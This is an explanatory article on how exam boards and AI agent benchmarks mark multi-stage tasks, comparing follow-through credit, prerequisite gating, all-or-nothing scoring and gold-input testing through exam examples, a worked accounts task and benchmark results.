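# Follow-Through Credit, Prerequisite Gating and All-or-Nothing Scoring in Multi-Stage AI Evaluations

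## How exams and AI evaluations mark work done in stages

Follow-through credit, prerequisite gating and all-or-nothing scoring are three ways to mark a task whose later stages use the results of earlier ones. Exam boards use versions of all three, mostly in mathematics and science papers. People who build AI evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do) now face the same choice because many of them test agents, which are language models that finish a job over many steps by opening files, running code and browsing the web.

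A task counts as multi-stage if at least one of its stages uses the output of an earlier one. For example, a candidate might have to add up a column of figures and then take 20% of the total. A candidate who adds wrongly and then correctly takes 20% of the wrong total has made one mistake but written two wrong numbers. The marker can deduct marks for one error or for two, or give no marks at all because the final figure is useless. In a task with dozens of stages, that choice can change the score from almost full marks to zero if the mistake comes near the start.

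### Mark types in exams

Many exam boards label each mark with a letter. *Notes and guidance* (2024), written by the English exam board AQA for teachers of a further mathematics certificate, uses M for a method mark, which rewards a correct method that could lead to the right answer. A B mark does not depend on method and might reward a stated fact. An A mark, for accuracy, rewards a correct result that follows from a correct method, and an ordinary A mark requires the true answer. In one of AQA's specimen responses, a student writes 5 instead of 6 while expanding a bracket, solves the resulting equation correctly and gets −30 instead of −29. The student keeps both method marks but loses the A mark.

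The letters "ft" after a mark change this. They stand for follow-through, which gives credit for a later stage that candidates do correctly using their own earlier wrong result. Another AQA example asks for a matrix (a grid of numbers) and then for its product with a second matrix, for three marks: B1 for the first matrix, M1 for getting at least two of the product's four values right, and A1ft for the product. A student who gets the first matrix wrong but multiplies it correctly scores two, the same as a classmate who gets the first matrix right but only two or three of the product's values right. Follow-through cannot give a student full marks here, but it can in the second part of a question split into (a) and (b), where a student with a wrong answer to (a) need not lose any marks in (b).

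Exam boards give more than one reason for the practice. Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* calls it "error carried forward" and justifies it as fair because it stops a learner from being penalised more than once for the same mistake. QCAA's *Mathematical Methods marking guide and response* (2023), from Queensland's exam authority, bases the credit on evidence, awarding the later marks as long as the later work still demonstrates the right understanding or skill. The two reasons usually support the same marks, but they conflict when an early error makes the rest of the question trivial, because the candidate has made only one mistake but the later work no longer demonstrates much understanding or skill.

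Dependent marks, by contrast, are a form of prerequisite gating, a rule that gives a stage no credit unless the stages it depends on have passed. AQA writes "M dep" for a method mark that a student can earn only after earning an earlier method mark, and "B dep" for a mark that depends in the same way on an earlier independent mark. Cambridge International physics uses "M" on its own differently from AQA, in that a student who misses an M mark also loses every mark that depends on it.

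A single question can use both follow-through credit and prerequisite gating. College Board's *AP Calculus AB Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025) covers a nine-point question from the American Advanced Placement exam. Part B asks for the slope of a tangent line, which is −1/4, and then for an estimate of a nearby point on the curve. A student who declares a different nonzero slope *k* loses the slope point but earns the next one for the estimate −1 + *k*(−0.4). For example, a student who declares a slope of 1/2 would earn that next point with an estimate of −1.2. The student must declare the slope, since a wrong slope that appears only in the calculation earns nothing.

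Part D of the same question gates its final point, which is for the answer. Students can earn it only if they earn both earlier points in that part and make no errors in the differentiation. One sample student wrote a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. The student earned the point for an attempt with at most one error but missed the point for a correct equation, so College Board ruled the response ineligible for the final point.

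Some marks cannot be earned with an answer that is wrong because of an earlier error. In Pearson Edexcel's *General Marking Guidance* for a statistics exam, every A mark is "correct answer only" unless the scheme prints it as A1ft. A stricter label, "correct solution only", requires that part of the question to contain no errors. This is the closest these mark schemes come to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives full credit if every required stage is correct and zero otherwise.

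Scotland's exam authority, the SQA, uses the word "must" in a question to make the mark for an answer depend on its justification. SQA's *Physics* (2022) asks what happens to an ammeter reading when a second lamp is connected in parallel. Suppose a candidate correctly answers that the reading increases but gives the wrong reason. The candidate still earns the mark for that statement if the question says "justify your answer", but gets nothing if it says "you must justify your answer".

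### Limits on follow-through

Exam boards limit follow-through credit. Cambridge International gives it only for marks annotated as follow-through. The International Baccalaureate allows it from one part of a question to the next and usually expects students to show their working. Within a single part, its examiners may still award method marks after an error, but they award no further A marks for work that uses the error.

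Whether a carried-forward error loses marks again can depend on whether it was the final answer to an earlier part. In an SQA example, a car accelerates from rest to 15 metres per second in 9.0 seconds. The candidate divides by 5.0 seconds, gets the wrong acceleration, and scores one mark out of three. Part (b) asks for the force on the car, and the candidate gets all three marks for multiplying the mass by the wrong acceleration. In a second example, about the International Space Station, the candidate uses a wrong radius for the Earth in part (a) and again scores one out of three. Part (b) needs the same orbital radius, and the candidate reuses the wrong one in the right formula. SQA gives only one mark out of three for this, because the radius was an intermediate value in part (a), not its final answer. The first candidate therefore scores four out of six and the second scores two, although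 each made one slip and carried it forward correctly.

SQA is stricter still when a chain of reasoning falls within one part of a question. A candidate who uses the wrong time to find a speed, then uses that speed in the formula for kinetic energy, earns two marks out of five, one for each correct choice of formula. If the exam paper prints a value for later use (for example, because an earlier part asked candidates to show it), candidates must use the printed value. This resembles the practice in AI evaluations of giving a system the correct intermediate result.

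Boards also consider whether an error made the rest of the question easier. SQA's *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024) requires markers to go on marking after an error, but to award marks only if the remaining work is about as difficult as the intended work. Markers use a cross-tick for follow-through that earns a mark and a double cross-tick for correct working that earns none because the error "eased" it. The International Baccalaureate leaves more to examiners, who use their discretion to award fewer marks if an error makes the question much simpler.

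Candidates can also lose follow-through credit when their result is impossible. At the International Baccalaureate, a candidate whose earlier error leads to a probability greater than 1 loses the final answer mark, even if the later arithmetic is correct. Pearson Edexcel likewise gives no accuracy marks for "manifestly absurd" answers. The reason is presumably that a competent candidate would notice the problem. Similarly, SQA mathematics does not normally allow follow-through from an error for the last mark of a "show that" question, because the result is already given in the question.

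Exam boards differ on how to mark a candidate who misreads or miscopies a number, a mistake that is little evidence of mathematical ability. After a genuine miscopy, AQA allows all the method marks but no A or B marks. Pearson Edexcel turns the affected A marks into follow-through marks. The International Baccalaureate deducts one mark for misreading the question but treats miscopying one's own work as an ordinary error. AQA forgives that kind of miscopy, and its own example of a misread is a student who copies 12.5 from an earlier line as 15.2.

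### The same rules for AI agents

An evaluator testing an agent usually works, not from written working like a student's, but from files, messages, answers, the state of a database, and a log of tool calls (the commands the agent sent to other software). *Checkpoints* are the points at which the evaluator inspects this evidence. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gives each task three to five checkpoints, which check, for example, whether the agent opened the right files and computed correctly. The agent never sees the checkpoints, which test only outputs and side effects that an outsider can verify.

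The simplest way to turn checkpoints into a score is answer-key partial credit, which compares each output with a reference answer and counts the matches. It makes no allowance for earlier errors. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, works largely this way. The benchmark's first version passed or failed each task as a whole, so an agent that got nowhere scored the same as one that finished most of the job but missed a final verification step. The new version compares the computer's final state with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The checkpoints have no fixed order because agents can reach a valid result by different paths.

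Answer-key credit and follow-through credit are easy to confuse because both give some credit for incomplete work, but they differ when an agent carries an error forward. A checking script that stores one correct number per stage will fail every later number affected by the error. To award follow-through credit, the evaluator must either rerun the reference calculation with the agent's wrong value or have a reader mark the work. In AI evaluations, that reader is often an AI judge, a language model that marks another system's work against a rubric.

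*LiveK12Bench* (2026), which tests models that take both text and images on high-school exam questions, tells its judge to count only "source errors" and ignore errors that follow from earlier wrong steps. *SoK* (2026) draws a similar rule from law exams, where a candidate may get an early legal point wrong and then reason well from it. Its proposed rubric for AI judges assesses follow-on errors against the candidate's own earlier decision and has a separate category for cardinal errors, which are defined in advance.

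Gates can apply to every stage or only to selected ones. *HEPTAPOD* (2025) has agents carry out a simulated particle-physics analysis and counts a stage toward the score only if it and every earlier stage passed. *HEPTABench* (2026), also for particle physics, lets the designer of each test choose which stages are gates. Failing a gating stage blocks credit for everything after it, but later stages can still earn credit if a non-gating stage fails.

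A looser gate blocks only the checks that depend on a failed one. In *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) ask coding agents to build business software from scratch and arrange the checks as a graph, with an arrow from each check to those that need it. When a check fails, the program labels its dependent checks as skipped instead of failed and still runs checks elsewhere in the graph. Checks on permissions and security are pass or fail, while those on multi-step workflows can earn partial credit.

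*FrontierChallenge* (2026), a set of 97 scientific workflow tasks, uses all-or-nothing scoring for its main measure, the share of tasks that a system completes in full. It also reports the average partial score. A task counts as complete at 99.9 points out of 100, which allows for small variations when three passes by an AI judge are averaged. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) shows how much all-or-nothing and partial scores can differ on the same run. In its example, an agent has to identify a film, name its director, find the director's birth year and carry out an operation on a playlist. If the agent misses only the birth year, its task success is 0, but it gets three out of four when successful steps are counted.

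Designers can also apply all-or-nothing scoring within each stage and average across stages. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web agents, reports four measures from strict to loose. Suppose a task has a two-step checkpoint and an eight-step checkpoint, and an agent gets all of the first and half of the second right. Scoring only complete success gives 0. Counting only finished checkpoints gives 1/2. Averaging the fraction done at each checkpoint gives 3/4, and pooling all ten steps gives 6/10. All four measures treat an inherited error the same way. They differ only in how finely they divide the work, which is a separate decision from the choice between follow-through and a gate.

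Another approach, gold-input testing, prevents errors in earlier stages from affecting the scores for later ones. The evaluator supplies the correct results of the earlier stages, whatever the system itself produced, and tests the later stage from there. *DISCERN* (2026), which examines agents on scientific discovery, tests three stages as separate tasks and combines the results into one score. It warns that neither the combined score nor good marks at all three stages give the probability of end-to-end success, in which the system completes the whole task from its own intermediate results.

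### One run under five rules

Suppose an agent receives a folder of company accounts and a task in four stages. It must open this year's sales file rather than last year's draft, total the quarter's revenue after refunds, calculate 20% tax on that total, and count the overdue invoices. The tax calculation needs the revenue total, but the invoice count needs only the file. The correct revenue is 480,000, so the correct tax is 96,000.

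The agent opens the right file but leaves out the refunds and reports revenue of 500,000. It then reports a tax of 100,000, which is 20% of its own revenue figure, and counts the invoices correctly. With equal weight on each stage, the run scores as follows.

| Rule | File | Revenue | Tax | Invoices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through credit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Answer-key partial credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 |
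| Gate on dependent stages | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 |
| Gate that stops at the first failure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| All-or-nothing | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Answer-key credit and the dependent gate both give 2/4 here, but for different reasons. Under the answer key, the tax figure earns no credit because it is 100,000 instead of 96,000, whereas under the gate no tax figure could earn credit once the revenue was wrong. If the agent had ignored its own total and copied 96,000 from a summary sheet elsewhere in the folder, it would have scored 3/4 under the answer key and still 2/4 under the gate. Exam practice gives some support to the higher mark. In International Baccalaureate exams, a candidate who gets one part wrong and the next part right can receive the marks for the second, unless the question includes the word "hence", which means the candidate must use the earlier result.

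If all the methods use the same weights, part of the ordering holds for any run. All-or-nothing never scores higher than the first-failure gate, which never scores higher than the dependent gate, which never scores higher than the answer key. Follow-through never scores lower than the dependent gate, because the two treat a stage identically when everything it depends on is right. Follow-through normally scores higher than the answer key too, but two errors that cancel can reverse this, because the final number matches the key while a marker who follows the candidate's own working finds a second mistake.

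Unequal weights can widen the gaps between scoring methods. *HEPTAPOD* puts half of its total weight on the last stage. If the tax calculation carried half the marks in the accounts task and the other three stages a sixth each, follow-through would give 5/6, the answer key and the dependent gate 1/3, and the first-failure gate 1/6. Scores also depend on how skipped stages are counted. With equal weights, the dependent gate gives 2/4 if the skipped tax stage stays in the denominator, or 2/3 if it is dropped.

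To assess the tax stage alone, an evaluator could use gold-input testing, which would give the agent 480,000 and check whether it answers 96,000. Conditional stage success, the success rate at a stage among runs that reached it with the earlier stages correct, would exclude this run from the tax stage's count. End-to-end success would record a failure, while a check of the last output alone would record a pass because the invoice count is right. *HEPTAPOD* can treat a correct final result as proof that a run cleared every stage because its last stage depends on all the others, but the accounts task has no such stage.

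### Where the defenders disagree

QCAA would treat the tax figure of 100,000 as a demonstration of skill. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), which marks image-reading models on engineering problems, argues instead that a correct step built on a flawed earlier one should not earn full credit, because its apparent correctness depends on an invalid foundation. The underlying question is whether a score should estimate the system's ability at each stage or its chance of finishing the job.

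Evaluations also disagree about when partial work should earn credit. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, allows partial scores only when they reflect real progress and some usefulness to the user. An item that meets only some of the user's criteria usually earns nothing. *PPT-Eval* (2026) tried that scoring scheme on presentation editing and objected that it could give 0 to an attempt that made meaningful partial progress.

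Other disagreements depend on evidence, such as how often an early error ruins the work that follows and how often an agent recovers. Another open question is whether markers can apply follow-through consistently. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports one answer to which an AI judge gave 4/5 with error carried forward and a human marker gave 1/5. It is also disputed whether the choice of rule changes which model scores higher or only the size of its lead. A further question arises when the score is used for a dangerous-capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards or a halt), which is whether the evaluator should count the stages a system can do or only the tasks it can finish.

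## The case for follow-through credit

Defenders of follow-through credit start from the principle that fair marking penalizes each mistake only once. College Board's *AP Physics C* (2019) applies this principle to American physics exams by telling markers to generally avoid double penalties.

In one question from that exam, a block on a string swings down and hits a second block, which flies off the edge of a table. The student has to find how long the second block takes to fall, how fast it left the table, how fast the first block moves after the collision, and the angle to which the first block then swings. Each answer uses the one before it. If a student chooses the right equation for the fall but gets 0.65 seconds instead of 0.55, every later number is also wrong, including the final angle, which comes out at about 50° instead of about 44°. The student would score zero if only these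 four numbers were checked. Under College Board's scheme, the student loses one point out of ten, because the later points are for using the right principle and applying earlier results correctly, even if those results are wrong.

Under an answer key, students also lose more marks for a slip the earlier it comes. If one student slips in the first of the four calculations and another in the last, they score 0 and 3 out of 4, although each made one mistake. SQA takes the principle a little further than College Board. Its mathematics markers do not normally penalise an error again if the candidate repeats it within the same question.

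AI graders can also penalize the same error twice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) lists "double-penalizing a single flaw" among the faults of an AI system that marks proofs. One conceptual error could block credit for several checkpoints and also trigger a "major error" deduction, which could reduce a solution with substantial progress to 0 out of 7.

Defenders also argue that a run that never reached a stage provides no evidence about the system's skill at that stage. This argument doesn't depend on whether fairness to a machine matters. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that tests whether an agent can remember a piece of information and use it later. If the agent never finds the information, the run provides no evidence that its memory is bad, so an evaluator who gives it a zero for memory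 is recording a failure that nobody observed.

### Marking the agent's own work, or supplying the right input

The two arguments lead to different procedures. An evaluator who cares about double penalties can mark later work against the system's own wrong value. Inspera's *Applying Error Carry Forward in Numerical simulation and Symbolic math questions* describes exam software that does this automatically. In its example, alpha is followed by beta, gamma and delta, each double the value before it. If alpha is 3 and a candidate enters 7 for beta, the software can accept 14 for gamma and 28 for delta, although the true answers are 12 and 24. Whoever sets the question has to declare beforehand which answers to carry forward.

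This procedure needs no extra runs, gives the candidate no help, and credits only work the candidate did. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the last point explicit for AI judges. Its prompt has the judge continue a student's reasoning to understand it, but forbids full credit just because the judge managed to finish the problem.

But follow-through credit requires later work to mark. An agent can calculate tax on a wrong revenue figure, but not if it never found the sales file and has no figure to use. The evaluator also has to be able to work out what a correct continuation from the wrong value would be, which is easy when the next step is doubling a number and can be impossible with research data.

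In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build a seven-stage analysis. It starts with videos of fruit flies and ends with statistical tests of whether switching on certain neurons changes how the flies walk. The agents tracked the flies so badly in the first stage that two of the later stages could not be scored, because the flies in their outputs did not match those in the reference.

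Horstmann and colleagues solved this with gold-input testing. They put correct tracking data into the agents' finished pipelines, which let them score both stages. They then gave the last stage correct inputs from every earlier stage. The table shows the last stage's average score over three trials, where 1.0 is a pass.

| Inputs to the last stage | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|
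| The agent's own | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| The agent's own, after correct fly tracking | 0.533 | 0.333 |
| Correct results from all earlier stages | 0.933 | 0.833 |
| Last stage set as a separate task | 1.000 | 0.733 |

Neither agent passed the last stage in any trial when it used its own inputs. With correct inputs throughout, Claude Code passed in two of three trials and Codex in one. Codex's gold-input score is about the same as its separate-task score, so Horstmann and colleagues attribute its failure to the earlier stages alone. Claude Code's gold-input score was a little below its separate-task score, which suggests that it also wrote a weaker last stage when it had to build the whole pipeline. Three trials are too few for fine distinctions, but the jump from the second row to the third is large for both agents. If only the finished analysis had been scored, both agents would have seemed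 unable to do the statistics.

Other evaluations use the score gap between the two kinds of input as a measurement. *PCFBench* (2026), which tests models on designing optical structures, runs the same staged pipeline once with the true results of earlier stages and once with the model's own predictions. GPT-4o-mini's end-to-end score was 0.380 with the true results and 0.215 with its own predictions. *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?* (2026) varies how much help the model gets in a test about business software. The model gets no help, the relevant facts, or the conclusions that follow from those facts, and comparing the scores shows which step is the bottleneck.

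### SciCode's gold solutions

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) already let evaluators choose between supplied inputs and the model's own. It contains 80 programming problems from the natural sciences, which scientists divided into 338 subproblems. A model writes one function for each subproblem and then combines the functions. The prompt for each subproblem includes code for the earlier ones, and the evaluator decides whether to use the gold code written by scientists or the code the model wrote.

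Tian and colleagues saw a use for both gold code and the model's own code. Gold code limits the test to the current subproblem, while the model's own code makes it more realistic, and harder because errors accumulate. They chose the model's own code for their standard setup, which produced the very low completion rates that made the benchmark known.

They also plotted how often three models of the time solved a subproblem against the number of earlier gold solutions in the prompt. The success rate generally rose with more solutions, but it dropped at seven and began to decline beyond nine, which they thought might be because the models had trouble with such long prompts.

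The rise is weaker evidence for gold-input testing than it looks. It suggests that models could do later stages if the earlier ones were solved for them, but each point on the curve covers different questions. A subproblem with seven earlier solutions is at least the eighth in its problem, and later subproblems may be easier or harder than earlier ones. The points on the right also rest on few problems, because half of the problems have three subproblems or fewer. A cleaner experiment would keep the subproblem fixed and change only what the model receives.

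### Shao and colleagues' rescue experiment

Shao and colleagues ran this cleaner kind of experiment on security exercises in simulated networks. In their main task, an agent has to find a generated piece of information, take a series of intermediate actions, and then use the information to get a final result. The short, medium and long versions require 2, 8 and 20 intermediate actions and are otherwise the same.

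Ten checkpoints track the agent's progress. A checkpoint counts only if the record of the run contains evidence for it, such as a reply from a service, so an attempt is not enough. The third checkpoint is the point of exposure, when the agent first sees the information and can first use the ability under test. Shao and colleagues report how many runs finish, how many reach exposure, and how many of the exposed runs finish. Runs that never reach exposure still count as failures in the overall result.

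On a task that tests reusing information after a delay, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15. Nine of Flash's ten failures happened before it reached the information it was supposed to reuse, so forgetting can explain at most one of them. Flash finished five of the six runs in which it did reach the information, but the overall score could easily be misread as a memory problem.

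Shao and colleagues first tried to help the agent at the reuse stage by reminding it of the information it had already seen. They learned almost nothing from this, because both runs got far enough to receive their message in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs finished anyway. They then read through failed runs and noticed that the agent kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others. So they wrote a "rescue" message that explained how to tell the two types of service apart, without revealing the information, its location, or any later step.

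A message might change an agent's behaviour just by interrupting it. To control for this, Shao and colleagues wrote a "placebo" message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful content. They generated 92 new copies of the medium task and ran each one three times, once with the rescue message, once with the placebo and once with no message. The messages arrived after the agent's second completed command. They fixed the run order, the messages and the main statistical test in advance. Seven runs crashed for technical reasons, five of them placebo runs, which left 87 matched pairs.

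The rescue message raised the share of runs in which the model saw the information to 95.4%, from 65.5% with the placebo message. The two messages led to different outcomes in 32 pairs of runs, and the rescue message did better in 29 of them. If the content of the message made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur in about one in 390,000 experiments. The conclusion holds however one fills in the five missing placebo results.

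Across all three conditions, 205 of the 210 runs that saw the information (97.6%) went on to finish. This rate can overstate a model's ability, since only runs that have succeeded up to that point see the information. The rescue message partly addresses this concern. It kept many runs going that would otherwise have stalled, and 86 of the 88 rescued runs that saw the information still finished.

Two details complicate this result. Agents that received the placebo did slightly worse than agents that received no message, reaching the information in 64.7% of runs against 72.9% on the copies where both runs were valid. The rescue's benefit over no message was therefore about 23 percentage points, compared with 30 over the placebo. The first 15 runs were also a poor guide to Flash's ability. It saw the information in one of five attempts at the medium version in that round, but in 65 of 90 attempts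 without any message in the larger study.

The experiment supports the argument about evidence more than the one about double penalties. Strict follow-through credit would not have changed the scores of the stalled runs, because those runs contained no later work to mark. Evaluators would have needed either to help the runs past the obstacle or to record the later stages as "not reached" instead of "failed".

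Shao and colleagues repeated the whole study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer model, using the same messages and copies of the task, and the result reversed.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 87 | 91 |
| Saw the information, with rescue | 83 (95.4%) | 72 (79.1%) |
| Saw the information, with placebo | 57 (65.5%) | 90 (98.9%) |
| Pairs where only the rescue run saw it | 29 | 1 |
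| Pairs where only the placebo run saw it | 3 | 19 |
| Finished, with rescue | 82 (94.3%) | 28 (30.8%) |
| Finished, with placebo | 56 (64.4%) | 40 (44.0%) |
| Finished after seeing it, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

The newer model rarely needed help finding the information, and the help made it less likely to find it. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 19 to 1 about once in 25,000 experiments. The drop in finished runs, from 40 to 28, is less certain (p = 0.08). Gemini 3.7 Flash usually failed after seeing the information, and the study does not establish why.

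This result both supports and weakens the case for follow-through credit. Counting only finished runs would show that the newer model did worse on this task, but not that it had become better at the first half and much worse at the second. That is a good reason to score the halves separately. But giving a fixed amount of help turned out to be a bad way to measure performance, because it removed an obstacle for one model and created one for the next.

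The study's smaller tasks also support recording exposure. One was meant to compare how agents respond to a second ambiguous result, but no agent saw one in 20 runs because they had generally changed approach after the first. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished four of five short runs and two of five long ones. It found the secret it needed in all five long runs and used it correctly in two. The other three got stuck on an extra search that only the long version required, so the lower completion rate isn't good evidence of forgetting over a longer delay.

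### Supplied answers can give too much away

One objection to gold-input testing is that a correct intermediate result may teach the system something. Tian and colleagues made this point about SciCode, where earlier gold solutions demonstrate how to write the next one. A supplied answer seems to help more when it is closer to the stage under test. *H$^2$R* (2026) used mathematics problems with three linked questions. Supplying the correct answer to the first raised accuracy on the third by an average of 5.5% across eight models, and supplying the answer to the second raised it by 8.0%. Some of that gain is legitimate, because the third question builds directly on the second, but accuracy alone cannot show how much.

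Reading the model's reasoning may not settle it either. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that correct hints helped most on the problems where models were weakest, and that models often used simple hints without mentioning them. A model could therefore score well on a stage it cannot do on its own by using what the evaluator supplied, without mentioning it in its reasoning.

How serious this is depends on what the evaluator hands over. A page of expert code can teach an agent a lot about how to write the next page, whereas a revenue total of 480,000 gives no clue about how to calculate tax. The most convincing designs hand over very little, as Shao and colleagues' rescue message does, or rule out learning altogether. Horstmann and colleagues ruled it out by swapping in the correct data after the agents had finished writing their programs.

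A matched control also helps. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about videos by first finding the relevant part. On 2,522 questions, it compares giving an agent the correct stretch of video with giving it a random stretch of the same length, so the difference cannot come from having a shorter clip to watch. Marking an agent's later steps against its own wrong value avoids the problem, because the evaluator supplies nothing.

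### Help can also do harm

Other models besides Gemini 3.7 Flash have done worse when given correct help. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) added hints to a hard database question. The average score across models rose from 5.84 to 7.33 out of 30, but the strongest model overall, a version of Qwen3, got worse. It had sometimes checked its assumptions by looking up real values in the database, but it stopped doing so when given the hints. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model longer and longer portions of worked reasoning. For 68–75% of problems, more reasoning did not steadily improve the results, and extra steps sometimes distracted the model.

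So a system can do better than its gold-input score. Estimates that combine results from separate stages can also be too low. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) examined a method that tests an agent milestone by milestone and combines the results. The method underestimated the true success rate on many real-world tasks, which they attributed to its restrictive assumptions. One of these is presumably that every successful run passes through the same milestones in the same way.

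The defenders' best reply is that an evaluator can detect the harm by also running the task unaided, which is how Shao and colleagues found it. Without that comparison, an evaluator who supplies gold inputs can't tell whether a low score is due to the system or to the inputs.

### When the error changes the later stage

When an agent is marked against its own wrong value, the early error may change the later task. Gold inputs avoid this problem. Suppose the agent with the company accounts had opened a file that listed no refunds. Totalling the revenue "after refunds" would then have required only addition, and credit for the total would have rewarded easier work than the evaluator set.

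Exam boards respond by limiting the credit, as SQA does when an error has made the remaining work easier. Markers at the University of Glasgow give follow-through credit after a minor slip in arithmetic or copying, but not after a major error or one that significantly changes the solution of a later part. The last condition also covers errors that make later work harder, where a candidate might otherwise lose marks for failing at something no other candidate had to attempt.

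Applying these limits requires a marker with judgment. A program can recalculate the expected answer from the agent's wrong figure and check whether the next figure follows from it, but it can't check whether the work was still as hard. Gold inputs avoid this problem by giving every system the same version of the stage, so they are better for comparing two systems on one skill.

Exam boards make an exception to follow-through credit for impossible results, such as College Board's example of a speed faster than light. The exception makes sense for agents too, because their tasks often leave room to go back and check. If an agent reports revenue ten times last year's and calculates the tax on it without questioning the figure, follow-through credit gives the tax stage full marks. Noticing errors is also a skill, and an evaluator who wants to measure it has to score it separately.

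### In use, nobody may correct the first mistake

A company that files the wrong tax return does not benefit from its agent having multiplied correctly. Tian and colleagues conceded this when they made the model's own code their standard, reasoning that it was closest to how scientists would use a model. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, raise a related doubt about starting an agent from a prepared state. Such states may not resemble the ones an agent reaches by itself, and success rates measured from them cannot be used to tell whether they do.

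Horstmann and colleagues found that agents did worse on three stages when they had to build the whole pipeline than when they did each stage as a separate task, even though the scores for those stages did not depend on earlier outputs. The agents submitted simpler programs and made formatting errors that they had not made on the separate tasks. Good scores on separate stages would therefore overstate how well these agents do in a long job, even if no errors carried over between stages. Follow-through marking of a complete run is a better measure because it scores the work the agent produced while building the whole pipeline.

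Defenders can answer that somebody often does correct the first mistake. Scientists already build analyses from separate modules that they have checked, and Horstmann and colleagues see automating single stages as the more immediate opportunity. A developer may also remove an obstacle later with a better prompt or tool. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, advised evaluators to make a basic effort to bring out a model's abilities, then examine the remaining failures and treat them differently if a little more work would probably fix them. The stalled runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash were failures of that kind, because one short message got most of them to continue.

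Whether follow-through credit is the right rule therefore depends on who will handle the earlier stages. Codex's 0.733 on the separate task is more relevant to a laboratory that trusts its own tracking software and would use an agent only for the final statistics, while the 0.300 is more relevant to one that plans to give the agent raw video and collect its conclusions.

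## The case for prerequisite gating

Some later steps are worthless if the step they depend on is wrong. *Mind2Web 2* gives the example of an agent that must find a certain paper and then its first author's email address. An agent that finds the wrong paper may still identify that paper's first author and copy the address correctly. Follow-through credit would reward the second step because it follows correctly from the first. But the user gets the wrong person's address and may well write to it, so the evaluator has no reason to check whether the address is accurate.

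*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for generating tasks to train agents, gives a business example in which the model Qwen3.6-27B drew up a four-week recovery plan. The plan used 970 units of a supply when only 770 were available, and called for 3,920 kits when there were trays for only 3,250. Any profit figure based on that plan, however carefully calculated, would include profit from kits that could not be made.

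A second argument is that a later check can become meaningless when an earlier stage fails. Suppose a security test for business software passes if strangers cannot see a private record. If the login page is broken, nobody can see the record, so the software passes even if it has no security. Ren and colleagues point out that failures can mislead too, because when a basic function fails, many later tests fail with it and obscure the real problem.

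This is close to the argument about evidence for follow-through credit, that a run which never reached a stage gives no evidence about skill at that stage. Defenders of gating can agree, and add that passing a stage after failing its prerequisite gives no evidence either. The two sides disagree about how to record such a stage. Shao and colleagues mark it as not reached, while a gate scores it as zero, as exam boards do with dependent marks.

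### Critical, non-critical and sequential nodes

*Mind2Web 2* scores each answer with a tree of criteria. The trees average 50 nodes, and the largest has 603. The leaves are simple checks worth 0 or 1, such as whether a cited web page supports a statement in the answer. Every other node gets its score from its children, and the top node's score is the score for the task.

The designer labels each node as critical, meaning that the requirement is essential, or non-critical. If *K* is the set of a node's critical children and *N* the set of its non-critical children, the node's score *s* is

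$$
s=\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if any child in } K \text{ scores below 1}\\
\text{the average score of the children in } N & \text{if all of } K \text{ score 1 and } N \text{ is not empty}\\
1 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Under the gate-then-average rule, an answer scores 0 if it fails any critical requirement. Otherwise, its score is the average of its non-critical parts. One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget is critical, the five items are non-critical, and all the requirements for the wardrobe are critical. Suppose an agent stays within the budget and finds four suitable items, but picks a wardrobe that is too wide. The wardrobe scores 0 even if it meets every other requirement. Because the agent met the budget, the answer still scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. If the agent had found five suitable items but gone slightly over the budget, the answer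 would have scored 0.

Critical nodes only open or close the gate. An agent that stays within the budget but finds nothing suitable gets 0, whereas a plain average of the six nodes would give it 1/6. A critical child that scores 0.9 closes the gate just as one that scores 0 does.

The third label, sequential, is for nodes where each child depends on the ones before it. Once one child fails, the evaluator skips the rest. If finding the paper and finding the email address are both non-critical steps under a sequential node, the right paper with the wrong address scores 1/2, and the wrong paper scores 0 whatever the address. The skipping applies only within that node, so in a request for contacts from three papers, misidentifying one paper would not affect the scores for the other two.

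*Mind2Web 2* reports the average of the tasks' top-level scores as Partial Completion and the share of tasks that score exactly 1 as the Success Rate. The furniture answer with the wide wardrobe counts as 0.8 in Partial Completion and 0 in the Success Rate.

### A formula for gates in a row

Many tasks are closer to a list of stages than to a tree. *HEPTABench* has a general score for them, which it calls reach. For a run with *M* stages,

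$$
R=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,c_m \prod_{\substack{q<m\\ q\in G}} S_q
$$

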